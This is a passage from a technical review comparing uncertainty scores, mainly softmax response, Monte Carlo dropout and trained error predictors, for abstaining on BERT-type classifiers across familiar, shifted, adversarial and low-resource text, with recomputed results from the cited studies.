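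Averaging dropout passes does much worse than softmax only in the two tasks with more than two classes. Dropout itself is probably not the cause. When Holm and colleagues lowered the dropout rate on 20 Newsgroups from the usual 0.5 to 0.1, macro F1 after rejecting 40% barely changed, from 0.949 to 0.948. Passes at the lower rate should differ much less from an ordinary pass, so if dropout were the cause, the results should have moved towards those of softmax. The gap may instead come from how the researchers turned the averaged probabilities into one score, which their formula does not specify, so these results are poor evidence against averaging. If they used the variance of the probabilities across classes, for example, the ranking would differ from one based on the highest probability when there are 20 classes, but not when there are two.

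### Calibration and running time

Softmax had a lower ECE than Monte Carlo dropout on four of the five datasets: 0.025 against 0.028 on 20 Newsgroups, 0.004 against 0.006 on IMDb, 0.028 against 0.037 on Wikipedia and 0.047 against 0.054 on SST-2. Monte Carlo dropout had the lower ECE only on Amazon, with 0.008 against 0.010. The results on unaltered text do not support the claim in Holm and colleagues' abstract that Monte Carlo dropout "produces the best uncertainty approximations", which *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) repeats.

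Holm and colleagues suggest that ECE favours overconfident methods when accuracy is high. This is partly true, but softmax's confidence on IMDb was close to its accuracy. Its ECE was 0.004, whereas a system that was always certain would have an ECE of 0.064.

They report that softmax forward passes are about ten times faster than those of Monte Carlo dropout, but the ratios in their table are all larger. Dropout took 12 times as long on Amazon, 36 times on IMDb, 75 times on Wikipedia, 84 times on 20 Newsgroups and 272 times on SST-2. These ratios can be reconciled with the tenfold figure because all five dropout times are within about 4% of one second plus ten times the softmax time. The extra second, presumably set-up time, accounts for most of the dropout time on small test sets but has little effect on the Amazon reviews.

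Computing the vote entropy took another 12 seconds on 20 Newsgroups and 216 seconds on IMDb, far longer than the passes took. It was faster on Amazon (194 seconds) than on IMDb, even though Amazon has more than five times as many test reviews. The delay therefore comes more from the researchers' code than from counting votes.

### The noise test

Holm and colleagues suspected that softmax looked well calibrated only because the classifiers were so accurate. To test this, they added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the BERT representations of the 20 Newsgroups test articles and compared confidence with accuracy again. With the noise, softmax was highly overconfident. Monte Carlo dropout was much less overconfident, even with dropout only in the final layer.

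Averaging helps here because the highest averaged probability is never above the average of each pass's highest probability, and it is lower whenever the passes predict different classes.

The test measured only calibration. Holm and colleagues did not measure macro F1 after rejecting the most uncertain noisy articles, so the experiment does not show whether abstaining would have worked better with dropout than with softmax. Softmax may still have ranked errors as well as it did on clean text, but its confidence was so inflated that a cut-off chosen on clean text would accept too many wrong predictions.

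Holm and colleagues conclude that softmax may be unreliable when accuracy is expected to be low, but their data suggest a narrower conclusion. On unaltered Amazon reviews, the classifier was right only 75% of the time, yet softmax had an ECE of 0.010, so low accuracy did not make it overconfident. In the noise test, the inputs also differed from the training data, and that difference is the more likely cause of the overconfidence. The test was also artificial, because it added random noise to the network's internal numbers, and real articles may never produce such a pattern.

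### Opposite results on the GLUE tasks

GLUE is a collection of English language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), or whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Two studies that tested BERT on GLUE reached opposite conclusions about dropout.

Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The Art of Abstention*, compared softmax response with the variance of the top class's probability over ten dropout passes. The variance score was nearly always worse. With the smaller version of BERT, its area under the risk-coverage curve was 13% larger on MRPC, 16% larger on QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and 24% larger on the main MNLI test set. With ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, the area on MRPC was 16.0 for softmax response and 43.9 for the variance score. These areas are sums over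 the test examples, so they can exceed 1. The larger BERT on the main MNLI test set was an exception, with a slightly smaller area for the variance score. Both scores used the same predictions, so the differences come entirely from how the scores ranked them.

Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, took more care over tuning and repetition. They trained BERT on half of the training data for each of six GLUE tasks, and used the other half to decide when to stop training and to choose the methods' settings. They ran ten trials per task, with 30 dropout passes. The 95% confidence interval for how often dropout beat softmax was 62% to 85% of trials, whether they used the mean or the variance of the passes. The midpoint corresponds to about 44 wins in 60 trials.

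The interval excludes 50%, so the advantage is statistically significant. However, the interval is calculated as if the 60 trials were independent, when each group of ten shares a task and its test set. An interval that accounted for this and for the small sample of six tasks would probably be wider. The win rate also doesn't measure the size of the improvement, since a score that is always ahead by a thousandth of a point would win every trial.

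Gu and Hopkins measured ranking with what they call refinement, which equals ROC-AUC if there are no ties:

refinement = 1 − (pairs in the wrong order) ÷ (correct predictions × wrong predictions)

Refinement is calculated from pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. In one example, two classifiers each make ten predictions and have seven pairs in the wrong order. The first gets six predictions right, which gives 24 pairs and a refinement of 1 − 7 ÷ 24 = 0.71. The second gets nine right, which gives nine pairs and a refinement of 1 − 7 ÷ 9 = 0.22, far worse than random. Both classifiers have an area under the precision-recall curve for correct predictions of about 0.86. They also both score 0.07 on Xin and colleagues' ranking measure, which divides the number of wrongly ordered pairs by the square of the number of predictions.

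Neither the choice of measure nor the type of score can explain why the studies disagree about dropout. Xin and colleagues compared two scores on the same classifier, where dividing by a different constant does not change which score performs better. Gu and Hopkins found an advantage for both the variance and the mean.

### The number of passes

Ten passes may have been too few for the variance score. Xin and colleagues tried up to 100 passes and found that dropout needed at least 20 to match softmax. If the probabilities are roughly normally distributed across passes, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is √[2 ÷ (T − 1)] for T passes, which is 47% for ten and 26% for 30. With ten passes, two inputs whose true variances differ by a third could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

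The average of the dropout predictions stabilizes after relatively few passes. In Holm and colleagues' experiments on 20 Newsgroups, macro F1 without rejection was 0.821 with one pass, 0.862 with ten and 0.857 with 1,000. The small changes after ten passes look like noise. Macro F1 without rejection measures the quality of the predictions, not how well the uncertainty score ranks them. Gu and Hopkins tested the ranking and found slightly better results with 30 passes than with ten, and little difference between 30 and 50.

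The number of passes does not fully explain why the two GLUE studies disagree, since Xin and colleagues needed at least 20 just to match softmax. They also found that a dropout rate of 0.01 worked better than 0.1 or 0.2, whereas other researchers obtained clear gains at 0.1. They did little tuning, and Gu and Hopkins saw considerable variation between trials of every method. A single training run is weak evidence on MRPC, which has only about 400 test pairs, but this doesn't explain why the results went in the same direction on nearly every model and task.

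### Which layers keep dropout

Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021) tested dropout placement directly in *How Certain is Your Transformer?* They used ELECTRA, a transformer similar to BERT with 37 dropout layers in its main body, and ran 20 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1. They trained each classifier three times and repeated the dropout predictions five times for each. Softmax response had a ROC-AUC of 79.7 on SST-2, 78.6 on MRPC and 78.7 on CoLA, where 50 is chance. The table gives the change from those values in points.

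| Score | Last layer only: SST-2 | MRPC | CoLA | All layers: SST-2 | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled maximum probability | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +3.2 | +5.5 | +3.2 |
| Probability variance | −1.9 | −3.0 | −1.4 | +4.7 | +7.2 | +2.9 |
| BALD | −5.0 | −5.6 | −3.9 | +5.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |

All three Monte Carlo dropout scores beat softmax on all three tasks when dropout was applied in every layer, but none did when it was applied only in the last layer. On MRPC, BALD was the best score in one of these setups and the worst in the other.

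A short calculation shows why dropout in the last layer adds so little. Suppose a two-class network ends in a linear layer. Let h_i be the value of unit i just before that layer, and let w_i be the difference between the unit's weights for the two classes. Dropout at rate r removes units at random and divides the remaining values by 1 − r. Leaving out any constant term, the gap between the two logits then has:

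mean = Σ_i w_i h_i

variance = [r ÷ (1 − r)] × Σ_i (w_i h_i)²

The mean gap across dropout passes equals the gap from a single ordinary pass, so only the variance adds information. The variance is high if a few units contribute most of the evidence. For example, four units that contribute 0.5 each give a gap of 2, and so do two units that contribute 3 and −1. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the variance is 0.11 in the first case and 1.11 in the second. This calculation does not show that the second prediction is more likely to be wrong, and in Shelmanov and colleagues' tests the variance predicted errors less well than softmax did.

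If dropout is on in every layer, the values h_i also change from pass to pass. The spread then depends on how sensitive the whole computation is to dropped units, which cannot be measured from a single pass.

Holm and colleagues tested a version of Monte Carlo dropout that repeats only the last layer. Their experiment shows that this is rarely worth the effort on familiar text, but they acknowledge that full Monte Carlo dropout might do better. Geifman and El-Yaniv's ImageNet result has the same limitation.

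Dropout placement does not fully explain the lack of gain. Xin and colleagues found no gain even though they seem to have rerun the whole network on each pass, since they describe computation that multiplies with the number of passes. Khallaf and Sharoff's running times suggest that they also reran the whole network, in their case multilingual BERT. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) varies dropout separately in the attention and feed-forward parts of 19 transformers, and notes that most earlier work did not isolate where dropout is applied.

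Full dropout is slow. On the SST-2 test sentences, Shelmanov and colleagues needed 3.1 seconds for ordinary predictions, 3.2 seconds for 20 passes through the last layer and 65.5 seconds for 20 passes through the whole network. They also tried a compromise that drops units only in the last layer but chooses sets of units whose values are weakly correlated, so that the passes differ more. With sampled maximum probability, this raised ROC-AUC by 3.2 points on SST-2, but did not improve the result on MRPC and slightly lowered it on CoLA.

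### Cheaper ways to get the same gain

*Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) confirmed the benefit of full dropout on the same three tasks, again with ELECTRA. Over six training runs, sampled maximum probability reduced the average area under the risk-coverage curve by 36% on MRPC, 22% on SST-2 and 13% on CoLA compared with softmax response. When the task was to label whether each word was part of a name, the two scores gave practically the same area.

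They also measure the gain in a setting closer to actual use, where a human labels the pairs the classifier is least certain about. If the human correctly labels the 20% of MRPC pairs with the highest dropout uncertainty, overall accuracy rises from 88.4% to 96.0%, which is 1.3 points higher than with softmax. All the remaining errors are in the 80% that the classifier labels, so its selective risk is 5.0% with dropout and about 6.6% with softmax.

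Part of that difference is due to training rather than dropout. The dropout curve comes from a classifier trained with Xin and colleagues' error regularisation, which adds a penalty when a wrong prediction has higher confidence than a right one, while the softmax curve comes from ordinary training. Adding the penalty reduced softmax's average area on MRPC from 22.3 to 14.6, almost equal to the 14.4 of sampled maximum probability without the penalty. The two were also close on SST-2, at 14.6 and 14.0. On CoLA the penalty made softmax worse, raising its area from 49.5 to 57.0, so it isn't a dependable substitute for dropout.

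Mahalanobis distance needs only one pass through the network and did as well as full dropout on all three tasks, with average areas of 13.7 on MRPC, 13.1 on SST-2 and 41.7 on CoLA. These tests used familiar text, however, and the same kind of score was much less reliable when Khallaf and Sharoff applied it to encyclopedias and news.

Both ELECTRA studies cut the SST-2 training set, the first to 2% of its original size and the second to 10%. MRPC is already small, with 3,700 training pairs. Holm and colleagues trained on about 12,000 texts for their smaller datasets and over 160,000 for Amazon. Scarce training data could therefore be another reason dropout looked better on ELECTRA, although Xin and colleagues found it worse on MRPC too.

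### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work supports the practical advice of Holm and colleagues better than it supports a general advantage for dropout. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) presents a software library for uncertainty methods and includes a text classification test with BERT. In that test, Monte Carlo dropout improved only the detection of inputs from outside the training distribution. A small ensemble did best overall, although its three members shared one BERT and differed only in the classifiers on top. Tran and colleagues studied questions about videos with sound and found that dropout can improve calibration while its ranking of predictions remains imperfect, a possibility that the noise test left open.

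Results on medical texts are more mixed. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) compares softmax response with Monte Carlo dropout, using 20 passes with every dropout layer on, on records that are not all in English. Dropout was better for predicting mortality, had mixed results for outpatient diagnosis, and did worse than random rejection for assigning several diagnostic codes to one record.

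The failure on diagnostic codes may occur because the passes can agree even when the network misses all of a patient's diagnoses. If the network gives every code a probability near zero on every pass, the variance is close to zero, and a system that rejects by variance would keep the record. This cannot happen in the same way in a task with exactly one correct class, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

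These comparisons all rank a complete test set or reject fixed shares of it. *UAT-LITE* (2026), a paper on a dropout-based method for BERT-type classifiers, instead sets confidence cut-offs on validation data and applies them unchanged to the test data, as a working system would have to.

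## Seventeen English datasets: familiar, out-of-domain and adversarial text

The English comparisons so far mostly tested classifiers on text like their training data. In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) tested the same methods on 17 datasets, covering familiar text, text from other sources, and text that other researchers had written to mislead classifiers. They concluded that no method beats softmax response consistently and by a considerable margin. Their tables mostly support this conclusion but also show some regularities that it obscures.

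### Tasks and methods

Every classifier was a BERT-base network, and there were three tasks:

- In inference, the network decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Varshney and colleagues trained networks on SNLI, MNLI or DNLI, the last of which consists of dialogue, and used the other two as out-of-domain tests. Four more datasets supplied adversarial examples.
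- In duplicate detection, it decides whether two texts mean the same. The training sets were QQP, which has pairs of questions from the website Quora, and MRPC. The only other duplicate datasets in the study are the two adversarial ones, so the out-of-domain test for each training set must have been the other.
- In question answering, it marks the words in a passage that answer a question. The training set was SQuAD, and five other question sets served as out-of-domain tests.

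The study compared softmax response with Monte Carlo dropout, using 10 or 30 passes, and with two methods that need extra training, label smoothing and an error predictor. Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence by training the network towards a target slightly below 1 for the correct class. The error predictor is a second model that learns from labelled examples to predict when the first is wrong. Many papers call it a calibrator, although here it is mainly used to rank predictions.

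The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve as a percentage, and lower is better. Dropout used 30 passes. The error predictor is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Training set | Test text | Softmax | Dropout | Label smoothing | Error predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | Familiar | 2.78 | 2.47 | 2.70 | 2.57 |
| | Out-of-domain | 23.34 | 23.81 | 22.42 | 22.47 |
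| | Adversarial | 32.40 | 32.47 | 31.70 | 33.00 |
| MNLI (inference) | Familiar | 5.47 | 4.92 | 5.18 | 5.16 |
| | Out-of-domain | 16.48 | 16.18 | 16.94 | 14.16 |
| | Adversarial | 28.39 | 29.18 | 28.55 | 29.57 |
| DNLI (inference) | Familiar | 7.36 | 6.69 | 5.13 | 3.88 |
| | Out-of-domain | 53.59 | 53.67 | 53.04 | 52.35 |
| | Adversarial | 51.85 | 53.24 | 53.67 | 52.91 |
| QQP (duplicates) | Familiar | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.08 | 2.04 |
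| | Out-of-domain | 31.72 | 23.61 | 27.92 | 31.09 |
| | Adversarial | 60.90 | 62.52 | 61.92 | 61.22 |
| MRPC (duplicates) | Familiar | 6.13 | 5.35 | 6.08 | 6.17 |
| | Out-of-domain | 40.46 | 38.21 | 39.05 | 39.82 |
| | Adversarial | 63.88 | 65.62 | 64.99 | 64.99 |
| SQuAD (questions) | Familiar | 6.71 | 6.00 | – | 6.15 |
| | Out-of-domain | 46.73 | 44.35 | – | 45.93 |
| | Adversarial | 33.69 | 33.05 | – | 33.27 |

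Dropout beat softmax on familiar text with all six training sets, but by at most 0.8 points. It did worse than softmax on adversarial text with every training set except question answering, for which the paper reports an adversarial result but doesn't name an adversarial question set.

### Duplicate detection and inference

Dropout's out-of-domain results depend on the task. It reduced the area by a quarter for the network trained on QQP and by 6% for the one trained on MRPC. On inference, it was 0.3 points better than softmax after training on MNLI, but 0.5 points worse after SNLI and 0.1 worse after DNLI, an average loss of 0.08 points. In their text, Varshney and colleagues report a 0.08-point improvement out of domain without naming a method, which looks like the same number with its sign reversed. The average gain of 0.28 points they report for dropout on familiar inference data matches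 the run with ten passes. With 30 passes, the gain was 0.51.

The QQP result is dropout's largest gain in the study, but it comes from one pair of datasets, and the tables don't show how much results vary between training runs. The area depends on accuracy as well as ranking. Averaging 30 passes may have corrected some of the network's answers, and the paper doesn't list accuracy for each method, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better ranking.

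Varshney and colleagues don't explain why dropout suits duplicate detection better, but their DNLI results show one way the task matters. On familiar DNLI text, the network was right in 94% of its "entailment" predictions, 91% of its "contradiction" predictions and only 76% of its "neutral" ones. The random forest receives the predicted class as an input, so it could learn to assign lower confidence to "neutral" predictions, and it nearly halved the area. Softmax response and dropout scores can't use this pattern because they measure the network's confidence in its prediction, whichever class it chose. Using the forest may lower macro F1, because it withholds more answers from one class, but the study did not measure this effect.

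The label "neutral" may also mean different things in different inference datasets, which would be a further problem out of domain. A network that has learned one dataset's convention would then apply it confidently to another on every dropout pass. This is a guess, and testing it would require breaking down the errors by class.

The error predictor had a smaller area than softmax in all six out-of-domain rows, even though it was trained only on familiar text. Most of the gains were below one point, but the largest, for MNLI, was 2.3 points, or 14%. The error predictor did worse than softmax in five of the six adversarial rows.

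Varshney and colleagues also tried a version in which a second BERT network predicted errors from the whole text. This was usually far worse than softmax, with an area of 14.72 on familiar SQuAD questions. They suggest that right and wrong answers look too similar in the text, whereas the class probabilities make the difference easier to find.

### Test sets that exploit shortcuts

No attacker modifies the inputs in these adversarial test sets. Their builders start from a shortcut that works on ordinary training data, and write examples on which it gives the wrong answer. HANS, one of the inference sets, targets three shortcuts, all of which lead a network to conclude that the second sentence follows from the first:

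- Lexical overlap: both sentences use the same words. "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply "The pilot thanked the nurse".
- Subsequence: the second sentence is a continuous stretch of the first. "The singer behind the waiter smiled" does not imply "The waiter smiled".
- Constituent: the second sentence is a complete clause within the first. "If the tenant paid, the landlord left" does not imply "The tenant paid".

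The PAWS sets do the same for duplicate detection by rearranging words, as in "trains from Oslo to Bergen" and "trains from Bergen to Oslo".

Confidence fails on such examples because it depends on the same evidence as the prediction. Suppose that 95% of the training pairs with complete word overlap are entailments. A network that relies on overlap can give all of them a probability of 0.95 and be perfectly calibrated on familiar text. If only half of such pairs in the test set are entailments, the network is right half the time but still has a confidence of 0.95. Pairs with less overlap, where the shortcut doesn't apply, may get a confidence of 0.70 and be right more than half the time, so abstaining on the least confident predictions discards the better answers first.

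Dropout offers little protection. If many units have learned the shortcut, switching off one in ten doesn't remove it, and the passes give the same wrong answer. Varshney and colleagues similarly explain that combining the passes makes the confidence estimate worse because the individual passes are inaccurate on adversarial text.

*UAT-LITE* is a recent check with BERT that includes a plain dropout baseline. The table shows the results when the system answered only if its confidence exceeded 0.9. ANLI is another adversarial inference set, and SNLI is an ordinary one from a different source than the training data.

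| Test set | Accuracy on all inputs (softmax) | Softmax: answered | Softmax: accuracy | Dropout: answered | Dropout: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 68.1% | 25.8% | 90.1% | 17.7% | 91.8% |
| HANS | 48.1% | 22.1% | 48.3% | 8.8% | 43.9% |
| ANLI | 31.1% | 20.5% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 24.5% |

On SNLI, abstaining works well with either score. On HANS, withholding 78% of the answers by softmax confidence does not improve accuracy, and withholding 91% by dropout confidence lowers it. On ANLI, both scores keep a worse set of answers than random rejection would. The areas under the risk-coverage curve also show this, at 71.3% for softmax and 71.4% for dropout, against an error rate of 68.9%.

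These networks were weak, with an accuracy of only about 72% on ordinary MNLI text, and stronger models avoid some of their errors. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested seven recent models that return probabilities over fixed options instead of writing text. On HANS examples where the constituent shortcut gives the wrong answer, the two models with under a billion parameters were right only 16% to 21% of the time and were overconfident. All the models with three billion parameters or more avoided this failure. The two small models handled the other two shortcuts reasonably well, so an average over HANS depends heavily on its mix of examples.

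Delaunay also found a problem that could affect anyone who uses a three-class network on a two-class test. HANS combines "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment". If the probabilities are 0.40 for entailment and 0.30 for each of the others, the prediction is "non-entailment", with a probability of 0.60. But the software computed confidence before combining the classes, so it used the 0.40 and gave 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Computing confidence in this order made the ranking of errors worse for all seven models.

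Larger models can still be confidently wrong about other things. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), a method that used only a model's own confidence had an ECE of 0.412 for GPT-4o on adversarial questions with false premises. The model's false claims were fluent and had high probabilities, so they could not be identified as errors from its confidence.

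### Predicting errors with a second model

Varshney and colleagues tested each kind of text separately, but a working system usually receives a mixture. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, built such a mixture and trained an error predictor for it:

1. They trained BERT to answer questions from SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia passages.
2. They ran it on 1,600 other SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from one outside dataset, and recorded which answers were right.
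3. They trained a random forest to predict whether an answer was right from seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the five highest softmax probabilities.
4. They tested the result on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from a different outside dataset, using the forest's probability of a right answer as the confidence.

The five outside datasets give 20 such pairs, and the results are averages over all 20. The outside questions in step 2 represent unfamiliar inputs that a developer can foresee, and those in step 4 represent inputs that nobody foresaw.

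| Score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Dropout, variance | 24.5% | 15.4% |
| Dropout, average | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Error predictor, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor, SQuAD and outside data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| The same, with dropout features | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The abstract compares the predictor's 56% with 48% for softmax and leaves out dropout. Averaging 30 dropout passes, which used no outside data, did slightly better than the predictor, and combining the two did best. All the scores in the table were applied to the same answers, so the differences come entirely from how they rank those answers. This is some of the strongest evidence for dropout on shifted text, although dropout required 30 times as many passes.

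The figures for perfect ranking can be calculated from the network's accuracy. It correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions and an average of 39% of the outside ones, or about 60% of the mixture. With perfect ranking, the system would accept all the right answers, then add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of those accepted, so coverage would be 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 75%. The coverage figures for the real scores depend on cut-offs chosen with the test labels, which a developer would not have.

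Variance across the dropout passes did much worse than softmax, probably for largely the same reason as with the diagnostic codes in medical records. A passage contains many possible answers, so the chosen answer can have a low probability on every pass, such as 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, and therefore a tiny variance.

### Why a mixed stream is harder

If all the inputs come from one new domain, a score only has to rank that domain's errors correctly. In a mixture, a confidence of 0.6 must also mean the same thing in both domains. Here are eight answers, half of them right, with their confidences:

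| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Unfamiliar questions | 0.90 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 |

The ranking is perfect within each domain (ROC-AUC of 1) but worse than chance on the mixture (0.44). A system that answers only the four questions it is most confident about gets just one right, because its overconfident errors in the unfamiliar domain rank above right answers in the familiar one.

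Kamath and colleagues found a milder form of this. At a softmax confidence of about 0.6, the network was right on about 80% of SQuAD questions but only 45% of the unfamiliar ones. A single cut-off just below 0.6 would therefore accept some unfamiliar answers that are probably wrong and reject some SQuAD answers that are probably right. At an overall accuracy of 80%, the softmax system was right on 92% of the SQuAD questions it answered and 58% of the unfamiliar questions it answered. With the error predictor, SQuAD questions made up 68% of those answered, instead of 62%.

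The predictor had its largest advantage over softmax when the test mixed questions from SQuAD and the unfamiliar dataset, and almost none when the questions came from only one of them. Varshney and colleagues tested whole out-of-domain sets, not mixtures, and trained their predictors only on familiar data, so their small gains don't contradict the larger ones here.

Passage length helps the predictor because it differs greatly between datasets. Without it, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. The forest can learn that softmax is less reliable on long passages, but this helps only if the next unfamiliar domain also has long passages. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use web snippets, and training on either one worked well for the other. None of the datasets helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

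Detecting unfamiliar questions is not enough, because the network answers many of them correctly. When Kamath and colleagues trained the same kind of forest to separate SQuAD from outside questions and used its output as the score, coverage at 80% accuracy was only 37.9%.

If a developer already has labelled examples from the actual new domain, it is better to add them to the question-answering network's training data and abstain by softmax than to train an error predictor on them. The first approach gave an area of 16.4%, compared with 17.9% for the second.

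Kamath and colleagues read 100 confident answers on TriviaQA that had been marked wrong, all from a predictor whose training included out-of-domain examples from NewsQA. In 62 cases, the answer was a valid alternative to the reference answer or differed slightly from it in where it began or ended. Accuracy on the answered questions was therefore probably higher than 80%, at least on TriviaQA.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

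*UAT-LITE* contains the closest recent repeat of the comparison between softmax and dropout, and its results support those of Varshney and colleagues. Dropout reduced the area slightly on SNLI, from 17.7% to 17.5%, and increased it on IMDb film reviews, from 6.4% to 7.0%. The results also suggest that dropout may help little with a mixture of datasets. With a confidence cut-off of 0.9, accuracy on the answered MNLI inputs was 88% with softmax and 90% with dropout. In an equal mixture of MNLI and adversarial ANLI inputs, those figures would fall to about 67% and 69%. This mixture is harsher than that of Kamath and colleagues, whose unfamiliar questions were not written to fool a network.

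*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) tested mixtures of familiar and shifted Amazon reviews. Its new scores compare an input's distance from training examples the classifier got right with its distance from those it got wrong, an approach similar to the trained error predictor. The best score, which also used softmax confidence, reduced the area only from 13.9% to 13.6%. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which ignores whether training examples were classified correctly, had an area of 22.2%. The shift was mild, since the area for softmax was 12.2% on familiar reviews, so there was little overconfidence to correct. Heng and Soh did not test dropout.

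Trained error predictors have become more common with large language models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains an eight-billion-parameter language model on the right and wrong answers of several other models. More often, researchers train a small classifier, or probe, on a model's internal values. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, using Google's Gemma 3 and five of the six question sets that Kamath and colleagues had used. Their probes predicted errors before the model wrote the first word of its answer. ROC-AUC averaged 0.76 on the dataset used for training and 0.71 on the others. The best transfer was from TriviaQA to SearchQA (0.83) and the worst from SQuAD to HotpotQA (0.53), much the same pattern as in 2020.

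Training a probe on four datasets and testing it on the fifth gave a ROC-AUC of 0.76, and restricting the probe to 250 of the model's 2,560 internal values raised this to 0.81. Choosing the 250 at random gave 0.79, so most of the improvement came from having fewer values to fit. The study did not compare the probes with softmax. It also tested each dataset separately, so it doesn't show whether the probes' scores are comparable across a mixture of datasets.

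Transfer also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes on a Llama model kept 81% of their lead over a majority guess on new question sets, while those on Gemma and Qwen models fell below that baseline. *No Answer Needed* (2025) found that TriviaQA was the best training set for such probes, probably because its questions are varied. Probes transfer even less well between tasks. When Jafar and colleagues moved probes between medical questions and reading comprehension, ROC-AUC was 0.50 in one direction and 0.49 in the other.

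## Small or mislabelled training sets: experiments in English, Danish and Finnish

Having too few labelled examples can leave the boundaries between classes uncertain, even in a network that handles the language well. If the network had little text in that language during pretraining, when it learns from unlabelled text before being trained for a task, it may misinterpret the sentence itself. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* found an advantage for dropout on Hindi sentences, but Hindi had little pretraining text, so the result doesn't show what happens when labelled examples are scarce.

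### Few labelled examples

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, varied the number of labelled examples directly, in three languages:

- In English, networks sorted requests to a voice assistant by intent, after training on 10,000, 12,500 or 15,000 examples. The shifted test set had 1,000 requests that matched none of the known intents.
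- In Danish, they marked names in news sentences, after training on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 sentences. The shifted test set had 109 tweets.
- In Finnish, they labelled the part of speech of each word, after training on 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 sentences. The shifted test set mixed hospital records, online forums, tweets and poetry.

The BERT networks were all pretrained on text in the language of their task, so the experiment mainly tests a shortage of labels. The shortage is most severe in Danish. It is less severe in English, where the task has about 150 intents and even the smallest training set has around 67 examples of each.

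The researchers trained five of the eight models from scratch. These were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, and included an ordinary LSTM, one with Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of ten. The other three models were versions of BERT, one of which also used Monte Carlo dropout. The dropout models made ten passes over each text. Another version of BERT, DDU BERT, made a single pass and could also score how unusual its internal representation of the text was.

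The table shows results for the largest training sets, with familiar text before the slash and shifted text after it. Calibration error is adaptive calibration error, which resembles ECE but puts the same number of predictions in every bin. The last two columns give Kendall's τ between uncertainty and loss (higher is better), using whichever score did best for each model.

| Language and model | Macro F1 | Calibration error | τ, single words | τ, whole sentences |
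|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, LSTM | 0.62 | 0.49 | – | 0.75 |
| English, LSTM ensemble | 0.64 | 0.09 | – | 0.73 |
| English, dropout BERT | 0.34 | 0.22 | – | 0.57 |
| English, DDU BERT | 0.64 | 0.00 | – | 0.87 |
| Danish, LSTM | 0.26 / 0.19 | 0.16 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.47 | −0.26 / −0.28 |
| Danish, dropout LSTM | 0.08 / 0.09 | 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.23 / 0.23 | −0.04 / −0.02 |
| Danish, LSTM ensemble | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.44 / 0.45 | −0.19 / −0.28 |
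| Danish, dropout BERT | 0.29 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.42 / 0.17 | −0.35 / −0.41 |
| Danish, DDU BERT | 0.25 / 0.17 | 0.19 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.25 | −0.24 / −0.38 |
| Finnish, LSTM | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.29 / 0.19 | −0.28 / −0.27 |
| Finnish, dropout LSTM | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.27 / 0.28 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Finnish, LSTM ensemble | 0.62 / 0.57 | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.29 / 0.19 | −0.28 / −0.31 |
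| Finnish, dropout BERT | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.14 / 0.18 | 0.14 / 0.08 | −0.19 / −0.16 |
| Finnish, DDU BERT | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.33 / 0.38 | 0.39 / 0.26 | −0.07 / −0.16 |

Dropout BERT's uncertainty correlated less with loss than DDU BERT's did on single words in Danish and Finnish and on whole requests in English. This is weak evidence against dropout, because the two models also differ in other ways and the study has no plain BERT for comparison. Dropout BERT also trained badly in English, reaching only 45% accuracy, and the dropout LSTM failed to learn the English task. In Danish and Finnish, dropout BERT used a dropout rate of about 0.44, far above the 0.1 common in other BERT experiments. Dropout BERT was clearly better calibrated than DDU BERT in Finnish, about equal in Danish and much worse in English.

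Ulmer and colleagues also report ordinary ECE, but it barely differs between models on the same dataset. In English it is 0.77 or 0.78 for every model, although their accuracies range from 45% to 81%, so ECE can't be used to compare them.

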